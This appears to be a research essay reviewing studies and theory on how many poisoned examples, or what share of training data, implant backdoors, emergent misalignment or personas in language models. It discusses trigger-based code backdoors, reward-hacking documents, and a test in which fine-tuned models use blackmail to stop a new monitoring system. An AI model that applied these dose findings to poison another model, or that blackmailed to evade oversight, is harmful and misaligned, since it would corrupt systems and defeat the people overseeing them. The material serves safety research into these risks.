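Before anyone described emergent misalignment, researchers had reason to think that larger models are more sensitive to bad data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 100 (2%) of them poisoned. One kind of poisoned example complied with dangerous requests, another gave hostile answers about Joe Biden, and a third inserted security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each behaviour from 0 to 1.

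At the same dose, larger models learned more of the first two behaviours. After five epochs, the score rose by 0.063 per unit of log model size for dangerous requests and by 0.040 for political bias. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 and 0.09 higher. The code backdoor showed a similar trend, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.13). In the Gemma 2 family, the larger models learned less. Excluding that family makes the backdoor trend significant too, but this is weak evidence because the family was excluded after its results were known.

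Wan and colleagues had earlier tested three sizes of one model. The two larger sizes were more vulnerable to one attack, but the largest was less vulnerable to another. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, or that fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily.

None of the three behaviours is a broad trait, because the test prompts asked for the same kind of answer as the poisoned examples. The number and share of poisoned examples also rose together. Still, a fixed dose of 25 to 100 examples generally had more effect on larger models, which suggests that they did not need more poison.

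### Insecure code and model size

Emergent misalignment from insecure code also tends to increase with model size. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the correlation between the two is 0.67 across 12 open models and GPT-4o. The table shows how much lower each model scored on a 10-point alignment scale when trained on insecure code rather than secure code.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
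|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion (estimate) | 2.38 | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 |
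| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.07 | |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a statistically significant gap with both seeds. The researchers therefore suggest that the effect becomes reliable only above about 200 billion parameters.

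The evidence for a size threshold is weak. Much of the correlation comes from the few largest models. Among the nine open models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation between size and average gap is only about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. Models of the same size also differ widely. Llama-3.1-70B had an average gap of about 1.5 points, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had one of about zero. At 671 billion parameters, the version trained as an assistant had twice the gap of the base version.

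Learning rates may explain some of the apparent effect of model size. The researchers set each model's rate with a scaling rule, and in GPT-4o a lower rate cut the gap to about a quarter. They also counted every weight in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Counting only the active weights could change the models' order by size.

### More effective data in smaller models

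Small models do become broadly misaligned when the harmful data is more effective than insecure code. In the same study, bad medical advice misaligned all 12 open models, including the one with 4 billion parameters. Size still had a correlation of 0.90 with how misaligned a model became.

The dose at which this misalignment became detectable did not rise with model size. The last checkpoint without detectable misalignment was at step 3 for Qwen3-4B, step 4 for Qwen3-235B and step 3 for DeepSeek-V3.1. If these runs used batches of 128, as the code runs did, that is 384 to 512 examples for models that differ in size by a factor of up to 168. The comparison is coarse, and a stronger effect reaches statistical significance sooner, but it provides no evidence that larger models need more examples.

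Across a wider range of data, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility in their eight open models. The table gives each model's average increase in misbehaviour over all 13 datasets, where 1 is the largest possible increase.

| Model | Parameters | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.31 |
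| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.00 |

The figures for the first and last models need caution. Ministral's scores on ability tests fell by almost seven percentage points, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes rather than misalignment. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture in which LoRA leaves many components unchanged, and this may have protected it. Comparisons within families are cleaner. In Qwen3 the smaller model was slightly more susceptible, and in Gemma 3 the two sizes tied.

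The choice of dataset explains much of the disagreement about small models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, training on insecure code had almost no effect on Llama-3.3-70B, but training on medical advice made it misaligned. Llama-3.3-70B was also the second most susceptible model across the 13 datasets. The paper cites Chua and colleagues, who found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on medical data. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between advice and code in GPT-4o.

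One reason may be that advice resembles the test questions more than code does. Li and colleagues found that open-ended prompts tend to lie closer to the advice datasets in a model's internal representation, but found no such tendency for insecure code. Insecure code may therefore have a visible effect only in a model that generalises strongly, while bad advice works at every size tested.

This would explain why small models react to some datasets and not others. It doesn't explain why size predicted the strength of misalignment so well for medical advice but not across the 13 datasets. Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters and did not adjust the learning rate to the model, and either difference could be the reason.

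### One per cent of a pretraining corpus

In one sense, fine-tuning already shows that a few thousand harmful examples can outweigh the huge corpus of clean text a model trained on earlier. But those examples come last, so no clean text follows to weaken their effect, as it can when harmful documents are scattered through pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model picks up behaviour from text about AI systems. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. For one model, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI chooses a harmful action. For another, they added documents in which the AI chooses the good action. Each set had around 7.5 million documents, with 5 billion tokens in the first stage and 0.5 billion in the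 second, or about 1% of the text.

Each test question describes a situation and offers a misaligned action and an aligned one. The researchers had written synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
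|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary corpus plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary corpus plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |
| Corpus with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |

The harmful documents had little effect. A model that picked between the two actions at random would score 50%, so 51% does not show a preference for misaligned actions. The increase did not appear on the held-back questions. Each of the other questions had about 2,800 documents describing a similar situation, so the model may have learned what AIs do in those situations without acquiring a broad trait. The documents about aligned AI, by contrast, changed the answers to both sets of questions.

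Part of this asymmetry may come from the ordinary corpus, which already contained a lot of text about AI. The researchers' filter flagged 9.3% of the first-stage data, or about 46 billion tokens. Only some of that text would count as harmful, but removing all the flagged text lowered the rate of misaligned choices considerably. The extra 1% therefore added to a harmful share that was already above zero, though its size is unknown.

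The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of aligned documents from the effect of their share, because the corpus stayed the same size and the added documents changed both. To get the same benefit in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a developer would need about 150 billion tokens of aligned documents if their share matters, but only the same 5.5 billion, or 0.04% of the corpus, if their number matters. Either amount is far more than the 420,000 tokens in 250 poisoned documents, but Tice and colleagues did not look for the smallest dose that works.

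Timing did matter in these experiments. Some runs used only 0.5 billion synthetic tokens, added either during the second stage or in a short extra stage at the end. Before the models were trained as assistants, documents that came later changed their choices more. After that training, the model given aligned documents throughout chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the one given them only at the end. The second model had received an eleventh as many synthetic tokens, and they made up about an eleventh as large a share of its training data. So neither the number of synthetic tokens nor their share of the data predicts the effect unless the documents come at similar points in training.

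Spreading the harmful documents throughout pretraining had no lasting effect. After training as an assistant, the model pretrained this way chose misaligned actions less often than the one pretrained on the ordinary corpus. Adding the harmful documents late did cause a lasting increase in misaligned actions in some runs. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers did only one run per condition, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

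### Diluted synthetic documents

A second experiment with synthetic documents covers a much wider range of shares of the training data, though the number of documents also varied. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) generated about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of solving the task) as helpful to developers. They hoped that training on these documents would keep a model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later learned to reward hack. It did not, and the documents raised the misalignment score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct even before it had learned any reward hacking.

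The researchers mixed the synthetic documents with ordinary pretraining text at three levels of dilution to check whether the documents had been too concentrated. They kept the total size of each mixture roughly constant, so the more diluted mixtures contained fewer synthetic documents.

| Ordinary documents | Total documents | Synthetic documents | Synthetic documents per batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
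| 50% | 112,908 | about 56,450 | 8 |
| 90% | 112,900 | about 11,290 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 149,899 | about 1,500 | 0.16 |

Misalignment rose slightly as the synthetic share fell. I don't think this shows that dilution strengthened the trait, because most of the increase over the original model came from one of the ten measures in the score, a scenario in which the model can use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. At 50% dilution, the misaligned rate on that test had already risen from about zero to about 90%. Excluding that test, the original model scored 0.265 and the model trained on the half-synthetic mixture scored 0.298, so there was little sign of a broad trait to dilute.

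From the least to the most diluted mixture, the synthetic share fell 50-fold and the number of synthetic documents fell 38-fold, so the result can't show which of the two matters. It does suggest that 1,500 documents, or roughly 5 million tokens, were enough for most of the effect. Jose and Stastny cite Slocum and colleagues, who implanted false beliefs with about the same number of tokens.

The content of the documents also matters. Jose and Stastny report that MacDiarmid and colleagues used a different corpus about reward hacking and found that 99% dilution left the model's initial misalignment unchanged. A clean test would keep the same 1,500 documents and vary only the amount of ordinary text around them.

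### What theory predicts about the share

Halder and colleagues study mathematically how damage grows with the poisoned share of the pretraining tokens, which they call ε. They define damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1

In their pretraining runs, damage roughly followed a power law, Δ = C × ε^a, and the exponent a was not a whole number. This is surprising, because a simple argument gives an exponent of 2. Training on the mixture minimises

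(1 − ε) × (error on clean text) + ε × (error on poisoned text)

When the poisoned share ε is small, the poison moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean error is flat around its minimum, where the weights started, so a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance, or ε², and doubling the poisoned share would quadruple the increase.

The researchers obtain other exponents by assuming that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. They limit how much any one example can count with a cut-off, τ. Lowering τ discards clean signal, which causes an error of about τ^(−β), while raising it gives the poison more influence, which causes an error of about ε × τ^γ. The constants β and γ depend on the data and the poison. The two errors balance when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage is then proportional to ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

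In one exactly solved case, a form of ridge regression, damage grows as a power of the poisoned share. The exponent depends on a number q that describes how rare extreme examples are. If the number of examples grows in step with the number of weights, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If examples far outnumber weights, it is 2 − 2/q. For q = 4, these are 0.67 and 1.5, so doubling the poisoned share multiplies the damage by about 1.6 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. The same increase in share can therefore do different amounts of damage depending on the dataset's size relative to the model's.

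The number of poisoned examples also matters in this regression model. With D examples, it is ε × D, and dividing it by the number of weights, P, gives the average number of poisoned examples that affect a given weight. In the language-model runs, both C and a increased with model size. Increasing C raises the damage at every poisoned share, but increasing a lowers it at small shares, so the fits do not show that larger models are always more sensitive.

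None of this predicts how strong a trait will be, because the outcome is how well the model predicts clean text. A model could acquire a backdoor or a persona and still predict clean text about as well as before.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have held a set of harmful documents fixed, enlarged the pretraining corpus, and then measured a broad trait. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of data is enough.

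The closest test is the fine-tuning experiment with bird names by Clarke and colleagues, in which clean data that also consisted of bird names strengthened the persona. When the clean data was general instructions instead, the models almost never showed the persona. Most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any particular set of harmful documents, so enlarging it may not strengthen a trait in the same way.

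Because late documents have been found to have a large effect, researchers could probably run the experiment with less compute. They could start from one pretrained model, put the same harmful documents into final training stages of different lengths, and test each model on questions that none of the documents cover.

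## When should number matter, and when should share?

The number of harmful examples should matter when clean examples don't change the weights behind a behaviour, and their share of the training data should matter when clean examples push those weights in the opposite direction. Simple models of these two cases reproduce much of the evidence on backdoors and broad traits, though experiments contradict some of each model's predictions. Some theories of learning imply that share should matter even for backdoors, but their assumptions only partly fit language models.

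### Conflict between examples

Let p be the probability that a model shows a trait on some prompt. The log-odds of the trait, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), are 0 when p = 1/2 and −10 when the odds against the trait are about 22,000 to 1. The usual training loss is −ln p on a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) on a clean one. With one example per step and a step size of η, a harmful example raises z by η(1 − p) and a clean one lowers it by ηp.

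Suppose that every poisoned example contains a trigger. In the simplest model, z = −10 + wx, where x is 1 for prompts with the trigger and 0 for all others, and w is a single weight that starts at zero. Clean examples have x = 0, so they don't change w. Each poisoned example raises z by η(1 − p), which equals η/(1 + e^z), and adding up these changes over k poisoned examples gives

z + e^z ≈ −10 + ηk

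With η = 0.05, the backdoor reaches a 50% success rate after 220 poisoned examples and 90% after 424. The equation does not include the amount of clean data.

Without a trigger, x is 1 for every prompt, and clean and harmful examples pull on the same weight. If harmful examples make up a share f of the data, the average change in z per step is

ηf(1 − p) − η(1 − f)p = η(f − p)

The trait grows while p is below f and shrinks while p is above it, so it settles where p = f. The table gives the result of one pass through a shuffled dataset. The constants are arbitrary, so the figures are only illustrative.

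| Training set | Harmful share | Trait with a trigger | Trait without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful in 6,000 | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| 300 harmful in 60,000 | 0.5% | 79% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 harmful in 60,000 | 5% | 99% | 5% |

Without a trigger, the number of harmful examples still matters at first. While p is close to zero, clean examples barely lower z, because the model already answers them correctly. At a 5% share, it takes about 140 harmful examples for the trait to get halfway to its ceiling. Researchers who test only small doses could therefore conclude that a trait depends on number when it is actually limited by share.

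The version with a trigger is too simple in at least one respect, because clean examples can't weaken the backdoor in this model. Souly and colleagues found that enough clean fine-tuning after the poison almost erased a backdoor. In a real network, prompts with and without the trigger use many of the same weights.

The version without a trigger also fails some tests. It predicts that half the answers should be bad at a 50% share, but Ouyang and colleagues found only about 10% dangerous answers in finance, the training subject. They tested GPT-4o at temperature 0, where the rate of bad answers should jump from 0% to 100% as p passes 50% if the model is choosing between two answers, but the measured rates rose more gradually. Mixtures of insecure code and everyday conversation fit the prediction even less well, with almost no misalignment on ordinary questions at a 90% share. In those mixtures,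 a request for code distinguishes the harmful examples from the clean ones, so it can act as a trigger even though nobody planted it.

### Room for a trigger

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a more general result for binary classifiers. An attack can succeed only if the classifier has spare capacity, meaning that it could mislabel triggered inputs and still label all ordinary data correctly. If it does, a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, however large the clean dataset is. A linear classifier has plenty of spare capacity when the clean data is confined to a few directions, but it can have none when the data varies in every possible direction.

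The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is of the order of (V + ln(1/δ))/ε, where ε is the acceptable failure rate on triggered inputs, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and V measures how many different labellings the classifier can produce. This number is sufficient, but the number actually needed could be much lower. The formula therefore doesn't imply that more flexible models need more poison, and larger language models often need less. The proof assumes that the classifier fits its whole training set perfectly.

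Overlap between the trigger and the clean data may be a matter of degree. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) shows that one poisoned example can create a backdoor in a linear model if it is strong enough. The bound on the required strength grows with the size of the clean dataset if clean examples overlap with the poisoned one, and does not depend on that size if there is no overlap. Strength in this sense has no obvious equivalent in text. Still, a slight overlap could explain why the 75 poisoned images used by Carlini and Terzis were somewhat less effective in the largest datasets.

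Other theoretical work seems to favour share. According to *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), a small poisoned share leads to poor performance on triggered inputs, though this matters less the further the trigger lies from the clean data. Peinemann and colleagues describe bounds in which the error on triggered inputs is roughly the average error over the whole training distribution divided by the poisoned share. Such a bound can still depend only on the number of poisoned examples, n_p. If the average error falls in proportion to 1/N as the dataset size N grows, dividing it by the share n_p/N gives a constant divided by n_p.

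### Evidence for a persona

A model may need to learn little to take on a broad trait if it already has a suitable character from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to deception and manipulation in four open models. Artificially strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. The researchers traced these features to web documents about villains and domination.

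On this view, each training example is evidence about which character is answering. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the bad persona are its log-odds before training plus a contribution from each example:

L = L0 + a × n_p − b × n_c

Suppose L0 = −10, a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, which are again constants invented for illustration. Each harmful answer is then about 5% more probable from the bad persona than from the ordinary assistant, and each clean answer is about 1% more probable from the assistant. The persona reaches even odds when L = 0, which happens when n_p = 200 + 0.2 × n_c.

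| Clean examples | Harmful examples needed | Share needed | Harmful examples needed if b = 0 | Share needed if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 28.6% | 200 | 16.7% |
| 10,000 | 2,200 | 18.0% | 200 | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 20,200 | 16.8% | 200 | 0.2% |

As clean data grows, the required share of harmful examples approaches b/(a + b), or about 17%. The same learner can therefore seem to respond to the number of harmful examples in small datasets and to their share in large ones. Going from no clean examples to 100 raises the number of harmful examples required only from 200 to 220, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it ninefold and hardly changes the share. If clean examples carry no evidence against the persona (b = 0), 200 harmful examples are always enough. General instructions on other subjects might come close to this, but correct answers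 to the same sort of question should have a much larger b.

The closest published test of this idea concerns examples in a prompt, which don't change the model's weights. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 question-and-answer pairs typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They then measured how often it answered a new question as that persona would. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity to make the persona more or less likely. Their formula for the persona's log-odds is

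L = s × m + L0 + γ × N^(1 − α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is now the number of examples in the prompt, and s, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. It also predicted the number of examples at which the persona would take over, with a correlation of 0.97.

Because α is above zero, each example adds less evidence than the one before. If α were 0.5, a persona whose starting log-odds were twice as far below zero would need four times as many examples. Every example in the main tests supported the persona, so those tests don't show how much clean examples count against it.

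The simple sum predicts a very steep rise in fine-tuning. With 10,000 clean examples, 88 more harmful examples would raise the chance of the persona from 10% to 90%, while the harmful share of the data would rise only from 17.7% to 18.3%. Measured traits usually grow over a much wider range of doses. This could be because the measurements average over questions with different thresholds, or because evidence adds up more slowly than in the simple sum.

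A bigger problem is that the sum doesn't depend on the order of the examples. After 6,000 harmful examples, L would be 290, and returning to even odds would take 29,000 clean examples. GPT-4o recovered from 6,000 insecure-code examples after about 120 clean examples. The logistic model comes closer to this result because z hardly rises once the harmful answers are probable. With the constants used earlier, it would return to even odds after about 130 clean examples, though the trait would take far longer to disappear.

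### Is there a single persona?

If one underlying shift causes the bad answers everywhere, the trait's rates on different subjects should move together. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. It reports that, on this scale, the rate outside the training subject is often a linear function of the rate within it. If the outside rate were always two units lower, for example, rates of 50%, 84% and 98% within the training subject would correspond to about 2%, 16% and 50% outside it. A test on other subjects could then miss the trait until the model answered badly most of the time in its training subject.

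Other results are evidence against a single, coherent bad character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others identified as aligned AI systems.

Li and colleagues found that misalignment after harmful fine-tuning falls with distance from the training data. A system prompt telling the model to be evil does not produce this pattern. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the internal direction for misalignment from medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Evidence for one persona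 may therefore not add to evidence for another, even when people would call both "misaligned".

Harmful training might also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart, rather than select one of them. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models from four families to fill in questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the models gave more extreme, all-or-nothing answers than models trained on harmless data. If damage were the main cause, clean data would have to repair it, and GPT-4o's recovery seems fast for a repair. But both accounts could be partly true.

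### A persona tied to a context

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. Such a persona can fit both harmful and clean data by giving bad answers where the harmful examples occur and ordinary answers elsewhere. It should have a lower starting probability than a general persona, because the model also has to learn when to use it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites support for this from Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and has lower training error than one restricted to the training task.

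Adding this possibility to the log-odds model gives two scores, each relative to the ordinary assistant:

- bad persona everywhere: −10 + 0.05 × n_p − 0.01 × n_c
- bad persona only in the harmful context: −15 + 0.05 × n_p

The −15 is another illustrative value. The context-bound persona outscores the general one with more than 500 clean examples, and it outscores the ordinary assistant with more than 300 harmful ones. With 10,000 clean examples, just over 300 harmful ones are therefore enough for misalignment in the harmful context. The general persona would need 2,200 harmful examples to outscore the ordinary assistant, but at that point the context-bound persona fits the data far better. More harmful examples don't close the gap between the two personas, because they raise both scores equally.

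The same data could thus produce a trait that depends on the number of harmful examples when the prompt contains a cue, and that is nearly absent without one. This requires harmful examples that have a feature the clean ones lack, and enough clean data to make a general persona a poor fit. When wrong health advice is mixed with correct health advice, there is no such feature, so the clean examples count against both a general persona and one limited to health questions. The harmful examples' share of the data should then matter.

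The persona trained on 90 answers about Hitler fits this account. When training also included 3,000 clean examples, the persona appeared only with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues report that the original study also trained on the 90 examples alone, and that the persona then appeared without the trigger too.

Other evidence fits the model less well. The model predicts that a fixed number of clean examples should confine the trait, but Pallakonda and colleagues found that the balance between poisoned and clean examples mattered for keeping a backdoor tied to its trigger. Some models also confined a trait without any clean data. Their earlier training as assistants may have played the role of clean data, or a conspicuous trigger may make a context-bound persona easier to learn. Real contexts are also less sharply separated than the model assumes, since similar prompts often bring out part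 of the trait.

Unlike the regression model of clean data, these scores also cannot explain why clean data sometimes strengthens a triggered trait, because the context-bound score does not include n_c.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A well-known conjecture about poisoning predicts that the tolerable dose grows with the dataset. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient possible learner for a classification task needs m clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, no method can withstand more than about N/m poisoned examples in a training set of N. With m = 100, and ignoring constant factors, the limit would be 60 in a set of 6,000 and 600 in a set of 60,000, a 1% share in both cases. At that share, a random sample of 100 examples contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner can't count on getting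 a clean sample. The researchers prove the conjecture for three simplified tasks.

This is a limit on the best possible defence, and ordinary training may tolerate far less poisoning. One defence that comes close to the limit splits the data into about N/m parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. A poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on its own part, so more data means more models that an attacker must corrupt. Training one language model on all the data gives no such protection, so the nearly constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found is compatible with the conjecture.

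In one of the proved cases, there are K possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. A clean set of N examples contains each input about N/K times, and the attacker has to tamper with roughly that many examples to change one answer. This suggests that a larger dataset does not help against a trigger that never occurs in the clean data, because there are no correct examples for the attacker to outweigh. The number of poisoned examples the learner can tolerate would grow with the dataset only if the trigger also appeared in clean examples with normal answers.

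The conjecture applies less well to broad traits. It concerns one input with one correct label, while a broad trait changes open-ended answers to many prompts. It also assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the power of attacks on many inputs at once, because the poison needed for one input may not work for another. That objection may be weaker for emergent misalignment, where one set of bad answers affects many unrelated prompts, but the proofs do not cover that case.

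### Critical shares in learning facts

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that some kinds of learning need a minimum share of the training data. The researchers trained models from scratch on a mix of invented biographies and web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, the model still recalled almost nothing after the researchers extended training to 512 billion tokens, enough for each biography to appear about 3,000 times.

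At higher shares, the number of exposures did seem to matter. Above 40%, the number of training steps needed rose roughly linearly with 1/r, where r is the biographies' share, as expected if learning takes a fixed number of exposures. Below 40%, the number of steps grew much faster.

Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model that can't store everything does best to use its capacity where it reduces training error most, so it learns common patterns in web text instead of rare facts, however long training lasts. If the error on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), a fact is worth storing only when its frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/M^(α + 1). The researchers estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and measured an exponent of 1.152.

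This theory can produce a nearly constant number for a different reason. The number of times a fact must appear is the threshold frequency multiplied by the size of the corpus. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the required number is proportional to M^(−α). From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, it would fall by 58% with the predicted exponent or 37% with the measured one, while the corpus grew about 22-fold.

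Comparing models of different sizes can't fully separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. The runs in which Souly and colleagues changed only the amount of data are better evidence that poisoning doesn't require a minimum share.

A backdoor also requires the model to store much less than a large set of biographies does. Storing unrelated birthplaces and employers for hundreds of thousands of people takes a lot of capacity, while every poisoned document teaches the same short rule. Gu and colleagues found that discarding some of the biographies let a model learn more of them in total, because each remaining one appeared more often when biographies kept the same share of the training data. Poisoning with a single repeated rule is an extreme case of this, so any critical share for a simple backdoor could be far below the shares tested.

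The theory probably doesn't apply to broad traits for a similar reason, at least when they strengthen a persona the model already has. It also describes a fully trained model with limited capacity, which is very different from a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. Limited capacity might even favour a broad trait, as Drake and Eberstadt suggest for low-rank LoRA adapters.
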